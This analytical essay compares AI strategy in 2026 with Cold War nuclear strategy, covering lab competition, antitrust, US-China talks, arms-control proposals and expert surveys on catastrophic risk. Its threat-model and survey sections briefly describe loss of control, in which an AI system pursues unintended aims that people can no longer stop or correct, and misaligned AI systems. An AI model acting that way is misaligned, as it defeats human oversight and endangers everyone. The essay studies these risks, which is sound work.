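The companies' main explanation for not slowing down is competition. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The letter, reproduced in the thezvi blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to "unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI backed the request as a company, in a statement quoted in the same post, but placed the need for a slowdown "at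 some point in the future".

In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the Manhattan Project also petitioned their government, asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first offering it terms of surrender. They could only ask, because the government controlled the bomb. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, who both signed the 2026 letter, had a good deal of power over what their own companies did next. They were asking for help to do something that each thought too damaging to do alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no single laboratory can risk slowing down.

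Amodei also argues for staying near the front because a responsible company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out, which he says then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that this method works best for the leader and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

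Critics point to AI companies' financial incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

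The February decision drew similar criticism. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned pledges as evidence.

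David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also thinks that Anthropic's proposals serve its interests, but he wants less regulation, while the Center wants more. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators while start-ups can't. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found little enthusiasm for the plan outside Anthropic.

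Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its intentions than the policies it asks for. A cynical company is about as likely as a sincere one to call for regulation that would burden its competitors more than itself, so such a call is little evidence either way. But a cynical company is less likely than a sincere one to delay its own product. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This is some evidence of sincerity, though six weeks is a modest sacrifice and outsiders can't easily check what caused the delay.

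During the Cold War, arms companies paid some of the people who wrote about strategy. AI companies now both write about strategy and carry it out. In the late 1960s, a reader who distrusted Herman Kahn's advice because a missile manufacturer had helped fund his work could compare that advice with official policy, which the manufacturer didn't set. Readers of Amodei's essays have no such independent policy for comparison, because he runs the company whose conduct the essays describe.

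### The law on agreements between competitors

If competition keeps each company from slowing down, an agreement to slow down together would help. In early September, the state lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest AI safety laws asked for such an agreement. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

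Two weeks later a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

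Nuclear strategists never had to deal with competition law. When Washington and Moscow limited their missiles in 1972, no customer could sue them for restricting supply. AI strategists have to work out which agreements would slow dangerous work without raising prices or shutting out smaller companies. Competition lawyers have long dealt with rivals who set joint safety standards, so strategists may be able to borrow most of an answer from them.

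### How many rivals there are

The number of rivals in AI depends on what one counts. Measured by each country's notable models and computing power, AI has two main powers, as the Cold War did. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, followed by South Korea with five and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero estimated that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build such models.

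The United States is far ahead of China in the computing capacity of its largest data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The capacity of the world's largest site has recently doubled every seven months. At that rate, a site with the Huawei site's capacity would have been the world's largest about 27 months ago. Comparing single sites can mislead, because a country may spread its chips over many places.

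The gap between the models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models at the start of December. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the size of the gap also depends on the skill being measured.

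If the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposal delayed American companies by the same amount, it would use up between two-thirds and all of their three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since a company could prepare data or test safeguards while it waited. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. Still, a waiting period that applied only to American companies would be hard to keep for long, which explains why Amodei's plan also calls for coordination with China.

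Counting companies gives a different number of rivals. On Stanford HAI's list, OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Alibaba, which had the third most models on the list, did not sign.

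No one can count the holders of open-weight models, because anyone can copy the files. Klyman and Piliero add that it is easy and cheap to remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data. But running thousands of copies at once, or training a successor, still takes a great many chips, so having a copy does not make someone a rival in every sense. A strategist can therefore ignore most people who download a model when assessing who might bid for superintelligence, but not when assessing the risk of home-made biological weapons.

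| What one counts | Number | Who would have to agree to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with at least 30 notable models in 2025 | 2 | The American and Chinese governments |
| Countries and territories named in the 2025 count | 7 | A larger group of governments |
| Companies that signed the White House accord | 6 | American companies, with no Chinese developer |
| Holders of open-weight models | unknown | Nobody could gather them all |

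The number of pairwise relationships grows faster than the number of parties. Two parties have one relationship, three have three, and eight (say two governments and six companies) have 28. One concept may cover every pair, so more relationships do not necessarily require more theory. New theory is needed when three parties cannot all meet a condition that two can.

### Three nuclear powers

The number of rivals is now a problem for nuclear strategy too. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each but did not cover China, which has been enlarging its much smaller force.

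With two powers, equal numbers can satisfy both, and Cold War negotiators relied on this. If three powers have forces of sizes x, y and z, and each wants to match the other two combined in case they join forces, the first wants x ≥ y + z, the second y ≥ x + z and the third z ≥ x + y. Adding the three conditions gives x + y + z ≥ 2(x + y + z), which is impossible unless nobody has any weapons. For example, if the United States, Russia and China each had 1,500 warheads, an American government that insisted on matching the other two combined would need 3,000, and Russia and China could then make the same demand.

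The older idea of second-strike capability still works with three powers. Each could keep enough submarines at sea to ruin any attacker, and one country's safe submarines do not make another's less safe. The concept of deterrence therefore survived the arrival of a third power, even though the usual formula for arms control failed. This suggests that in a two-power theory of AI, ideas about what a single party needs will last better than ideas about balance between parties.

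### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have begun to treat AI as a matter between the two of them. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed this hotline in his November essay. The idea comes from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

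Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

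It is too early to call any of this arms control. In 1972 each superpower could promise to limit missiles because it owned them. If the US government promised that American AI would stay below some level of ability, it would be promising how private companies would behave, and it would need a way to hold them to it. Klyman and Piliero suggest adopting a rule like the one in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its private companies do in space. A government that had to answer for an AI catastrophe would have a reason to supervise its developers.

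### Why arms control is hard for AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter for Perry World House's collection, ask why states have managed to regulate nuclear and chemical technologies, which also have civilian uses, but seem unlikely to do the same for AI. Their answer depends on how easily an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces.

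Warships look different from cargo ships, so inspectors can count them from a distance. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart from outside, but their uses are limited. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency can examine a power station closely and still learn little about the country's tanks, aircraft or industrial secrets. AI is hard to inspect on both counts, because the same software can plan deliveries or an attack, and it is becoming part of almost everything. Inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would see algorithms, data and plans that no state or company wants to reveal. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

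An agreement is possible only if states will accept inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating reliably. Ships can be checked with little intrusion. Nuclear plants require intrusive inspections, but states will accept them. According to this argument, AI also requires intrusive inspections, but states would accept only light ones, and better relations between governments would not change that enough to allow an agreement.

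Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to stop trying to limit AI itself and instead try to keep military AI recognisable, which would lower m. They point out that governments have made technologies easier to tell apart before, often for unrelated reasons. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the superpowers had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because these could carry more. Satellites could then distinguish the two.

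They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to do this deliberately. Its members would agree that AI in weapons must carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware, or follow reasoning that people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same rules to get its military technology or protection. The proposed cartel is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders. That group was formed partly to keep commercial competition fair and later addressed the spread of weapons.

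Vaynman and Volpe give three commercial reasons why companies would join:

- Some buyers pay more for certified goods, as they do for wood from forests that the Forest Stewardship Council has approved.
- Exclusion can be expensive. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.
- Governments can provide enforcement that companies could not build for themselves, such as the customs checks behind the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

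Governments are large buyers of AI, so similar incentives could work. But a cartel member could cheat by leaving off the digital mark that declares a system to be military. Inspectors would then have to search the unmarked systems, which is the task that put AI in the dead zone. Separate hardware looks more promising because it is harder to fake.

Vaynman and Volpe also say that no single country could enforce the rules, because AI lacks the bottlenecks of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. Their example is the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, despite American export controls. That success does show that the controls leaked or that good methods partly made up for missing chips. But Stanford HAI's report directly contradicts the claim that AI has no such bottleneck, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Whoever controls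 access to that supply has more power to enforce rules than the chapter allows, at least until other manufacturers catch up.

In a footnote, they say the cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long, the gain from cheating were limited, and reaching AGI first did not let a state eliminate its rivals. They assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because companies lead the field and like publicity. That assumption looked more reasonable in 2025 than it does now that companies keep stronger models unreleased and disclose less about the ones they sell. If superintelligence would bring a decisive and lasting advantage, these conditions would not hold, and the cartel would fail in the case where it would matter most. It is better suited to regulating drones and targeting software.

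The plan also needs companies to coordinate with one another, which would expose them to lawsuits unless governments took part and the law allowed it. Vaynman and Volpe include both states and companies from the start, so governments would at least be in a position to give the necessary permission.

The proposal is mixed evidence on the plateau analogy. Vaynman and Volpe started from a real difference between AI and nuclear weapons and reached a recommendation absent from the usual calls for an atomic agency for AI. But the kind of institution they recommend has existed since the 1970s. Their addition is to make companies members alongside states, because companies control much of what the institution would regulate.

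### Whether governments will take over

A defender of the analogy can reply that private leadership is temporary. Chemists at a Berlin research institute discovered fission in 1938, and within a few years governments had taken charge of the important nuclear work. If governments also take over AI, companies will become contractors, and the United States and China will face each other much as the Cold War superpowers did.

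Some recent events support this. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the Trump administration is regularly blocking the release of advanced models on unspecified criteria. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In September the White House had asked for little more than self-policing. VandeHei and Allen, writing in the same week as Hashim and colleagues, saw no new laws and no real enforcement. The accounts are compatible if the administration is relying on informal pressure, which a company might resist or a later president might drop.

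Congress is considering three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time.

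Many campaigners want binding rules of this kind. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups told the Senate that the government, not the companies, must set mandatory safety standards. Leading companies have published their own blueprints for federal laws, so the argument is increasingly about how strict the rules should be.

Even the strictest bill would give the government much less control over AI than it had over nuclear weapons. A power to block releases would not cover a company's internal use of its models, which includes using them to help build their successors. Evaluators and speed limits would give the government some control over this internal work, but the company would still decide what to train, how much to spend and whom to hire. The government's role would be closer to regulating aircraft or nuclear power stations than to owning nuclear weapons.

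A full takeover would be far harder. The Manhattan Project built a new industry for about $2 billion at the time, but a government taking over AI would have to acquire companies that already exist. Anthropic hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI has been seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In an emergency, a government might seize the companies instead of buying them. President Truman tried that with the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it without Congress. Congress might well agree to a takeover after a serious AI disaster, but neither the accord nor the three bills would bring about a takeover.

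State control would make some strategies easier to carry out. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller observes that private companies can resist costly measures to protect data centres from attack if they don't see the need. He adds that leaving data centres exposed to reassure a rival would be politically difficult for the same reason. A government that owned the data centres could order either protection or exposure. Its strategists could then treat national policy as a single choice, as nuclear strategists did.

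It is less clear that an American government takeover of AI companies would settle ideas about AI strategy. Nuclear history provides little evidence that state ownership settled nuclear strategy, except perhaps through secrecy, which protected weak theories from correction. A takeover would also leave Chinese companies, and developers in South Korea and France, outside American control. It could stop American companies from publishing new open-weight models, but people everywhere would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

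## Surveys and expert disagreement about what the danger is

The argument over who should control AI is partly an argument about what could go wrong. A government takeover of AI would reassure people who fear reckless companies but alarm people who fear a government with unchecked power. Strategists call an account of what could go wrong a threat model. It describes who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and how likely each step is.

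People who doubt the plateau analogy say that nuclear strategists shared a threat model and that AI strategists do not. In the nuclear model, one government attacks another with bombers or missiles, either by surprise or because a crisis has escalated. Most concepts of the golden age deal with a step in that sequence. For example, second-strike capability is the victim's ability to retaliate after an attack, and crisis stability concerns the pressure to launch first. AI strategists who fear different sequences of events may need different theories.

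### Five threat models

Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe fall under one of these headings:

- **Loss of control:** an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and people can no longer stop or correct it.
- **Misuse by small groups:** terrorists or criminals use AI to make biological weapons or to attack vital computer systems.
- **War between states:** fear of a rival's AI, or weapons that act too fast for people to intervene, leads governments into a war.
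- **Seizure of power:** a government, company or faction uses AI to rule without needing the cooperation of soldiers, workers or voters.
- **Gradual social harm:** AI slowly takes over work and decisions, spreads falsehoods or widens inequality, without any single disaster.

Measures against one danger can make another worse. A ban on open-weight models would hinder terrorists but would also leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies and governments, which is what people who fear a seizure of power want to avoid. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, lists among the risks of AI both national decline from adopting it too slowly and the displacement of human decision-makers from adopting too much of it.

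### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the newest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, respondents were asked for the probability that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

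Suppose a costly safety measure is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 10 percent. An adviser who relies on the survey's median estimate would reject the measure, while one who relies on the mean from the same survey would accept it.

The question did not specify a time frame or a cause. Two researchers with identical beliefs could therefore answer differently if one was thinking of the next twenty years and the other of the next thousand, and researchers who both answered 5 percent might have had quite different catastrophes in mind.

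The answers in these surveys depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2047. When they asked about the full automation of every occupation, it was 2116, 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of such forecasts that the median answer to the question about tasks had been 2060 a year earlier, so a year of progress moved the median by 13 years, far less than the change of wording did.

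The choice of respondents matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most. Some researchers give figures as high or higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure assumes that condition, his disagreement with Irving could be larger or smaller than 20 points.

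Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. When asked for the most likely cause, the models gave loss of control in 88 percent of their answers and almost never gave malicious use. But 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. A strategist who used them to find out what experts think could conclude that experts had settled what the threat is.

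### Which dangers experts fear most

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about causes separately. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030, doing this for each risk they knew about from a list of 24. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

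Experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe if nobody takes new measures was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the averages for five of them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical, affordable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
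| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI systems | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts also named the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, but only 26.8 percent of them did so. Concentration of power came second with 23.5 percent, followed by disinformation with 22.1 percent. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5 percent would have named each risk, so even the most common choice was only about twice as frequent as expected by chance.

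These averages are too imprecise to rank the dangers. The 95 percent interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, and the one for concentration of power runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. If restricting powerful models halved the first risk and raised the second by half, the first average would fall by 10.5 points and the second would rise by 9. That would be a small net benefit if the two catastrophes were equally bad, but the intervals overlap so much that the restriction could easily do net harm.

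The experts may also be unusually worried, since people who volunteer for a study of AI risk tend to take it seriously. A loss of $100 billion is also very far from extinction. In tournaments that counted only much larger disasters, such as those killing 800 million people, forecasters gave probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

Foreign policy experts disagree about who will be able to develop frontier AI. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46 percent expect only a few actors to have that ability in 2035, while 54 percent expect dozens of states and other groups to have it. Few gave an answer in between. The first group apparently expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, and the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier AI cheap to develop. If only a few actors can develop it, the more pressing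 worry is a seizure of power; if dozens can, it is misuse. The experts largely agreed that governments are doing badly. More than 80 percent expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5 percent thought regulators and courts would keep up.

### How far forecasts have converged

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as an AI system on sale that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80 percent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming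 this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The panel also rates how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In the nine months after the summer of 2025, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, and 74 percent stayed within one point. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May and June both groups also judged a major harmful event driven by AI to be more likely than not by 2050. These forecasts suggest that experts are coming to agree that AI will matter a great deal and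 do some serious damage. But they could agree on both points and still recommend opposite policies, because neither forecast identifies the main danger.

*Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, originally presented 23 percent as the chance that experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. A forecaster who was certain of moderate progress but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid would have given the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance of progress that everyone would call rapid. The institute corrected the post after readers pointed out the error.

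No survey can show that a consensus is correct. The experts who answered in April and May expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care. Forecasters can check errors like these within a year. Nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance of extinction, and people may not survive to correct one that is too low.

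Events sometimes resolve disagreements that argument did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

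### Putting opponents together

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement, might succeed where their own method did not. Rosenberg and colleagues, whom they cite, had already tried it with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The concerned group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

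The participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, and they expected one of the best questions to narrow the twenty-point gap between them by only about one point. They were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and about large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. The group was small, so the figures are weak evidence about experts in general, but the study gives reason to doubt that discussion alone will produce agreement.

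In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", also widely read, in which they expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did. At a workshop that July, participants from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and failed to find any. Their joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, lists eleven points of agreement.

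Both sides think alignment is unsolved, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that a secret surge in AI capabilities would be dangerous. They also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", a system that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both think that if anyone builds and deploys such a system within the next decade, its effects will not be normal at all.

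The remaining dispute is mostly about how anyone could build strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace. Slow diffusion is also central to their wider argument. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think progress will accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. The two sides are working on measurements that would show early whose forecast is right. This seems the most promising route to agreement, because neither side has to persuade the other first.

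AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, gives a less hopeful reason for the remaining gap: people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

Both sides were well informed, and both expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction now looks wrong, at least in mathematics, more than two years before that date. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of AI-generated mathematics, and Klainerman cites a newspaper headline in which a mathematician complains that the company has "annihilated my field of research". Mathematics needs no laboratory, so the prediction may hold for longer in biology or physics.

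RAND researchers have looked for common ground in shared goals. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way to coexist with AI systems that leaves people with meaningful control over their lives, and an international security arrangement stable enough for anyone to achieve that coexistence. In an introduction to the Chinese edition, Yuan (2026) describes a debate between a camp that insists on rapid progress and a camp that sees AI as a threat to human existence. Yuan was most struck by the claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

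Both camps and both governments can accept these goals, which is useful for starting talks. But each camp already believes that its own policy is the one that protects human control. People can cite self-determination as a reason to hurry if they fear Chinese domination, or as a reason to stop if they fear an uncontrollable AI.

Some sceptics reject the terms of the debate. Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that machines can observe, predict and act in war, but that judgement depends on values and commitments that they lack. He sees more familiar dangers, such as leaders starting long wars because they expect too much of AI, or a financial crisis when investors lose faith in it. He adds that companies and defence contractors can use frightening stories about AGI to sell their products. This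 commercial motive is a good reason to distrust the stories, but it is weak evidence that the probability is near zero. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using a narrower definition of AGI, in effect gave it about a 20 percent chance by 2039 (25 percent of 80 percent).

### Whether speed is the danger or the remedy

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in separate chapters of the Perry World House collection, draw opposite conclusions about the speed of AGI development. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Each state then assumes the worst and arms itself, which frightens its rivals into doing the same. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to this kind of uncertainty. In her view, a quick and fairly open race would shorten the dangerous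 period. She adds that once AGI exists, governments could avoid misreading each other by using it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

Brundage thinks haste itself causes the danger. Developers cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and under their policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if their rivals do. Security is also too weak to stop a determined state from stealing a leading model. As AI becomes more capable, developers lose their simplest argument for its safety, that it isn't clever enough to do much harm.

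Experts also expect AGI at very different times. In 2025, Kreps expected it in 15 to 30 years. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A simple model shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose each year of uncertainty adds one percentage point to the risk of war, and haste adds 25/T points if AGI arrives in T years. Together they add T + 25/T points, and this total is lowest when T is five.

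- With 20 years to go, the total is about 21 points. Hurrying so that AGI arrives in ten years cuts it to 12.5.
- With two years to go, the total is 14.5 points. Slowing down so that AGI arrives in five years cuts it to 10.

With these invented numbers, Kreps and Brundage would each be giving the right advice for the date they expect. Progress during 2026 has been closer to Brundage's forecast, which favours his advice.

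They also disagree about openness. Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can see benchmark scores, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, though she accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The collection's editors think much depends on whether competition makes openness less likely. So far it appears to, since the leading companies have become more secretive. A fast, secret race would combine the danger Kreps fears with the one Brundage fears.

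### What nuclear strategists disagreed about

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, everyone had the same proof of what an atomic bomb does to a city. But nuclear strategists still disagreed about much else, so they only partly shared a threat model.

In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, while the Army and Navy expected far fewer. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, which meant the gap was in America's favour. The dispute was about something satellites could photograph, and it ended within months of the photographs.

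American experts disagreed about what Soviet leaders intended, and photographs could not settle the question. George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union, thought its leaders were cautious and the threat was mainly political. Paul Nitze, the main author of a secret policy paper of 1950, thought they wanted to dominate the world and would take more risks as their arsenal grew. In 1976 the CIA gave outside experts, known as Team B, the same intelligence as its own analysts, and Team B reached much more alarming conclusions about Soviet aims. More evidence did not resolve the disagreement, because each side could interpret it to fit its own view.

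They also disagreed about how likely a nuclear war was. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later judged that the risk had been small.

The effects of nuclear war came into dispute again in 1983, when Carl Sagan and four other scientists published calculations of nuclear winter. In their model, smoke from burning cities could cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25 °C. Within three years, other scientists had calculated a much milder cooling. The dispute could have mattered a great deal to deterrence theory. Deterrence holds when the climate damage an attacker would suffer, plus the expected damage from retaliation, exceeds the gain from attacking. If the climate damage alone exceeds that gain, an attack makes no sense even when there is no chance of retaliation,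 and the victim does not need a second-strike capability. Uncertainty about the cooling made the finding easier for strategists to ignore.

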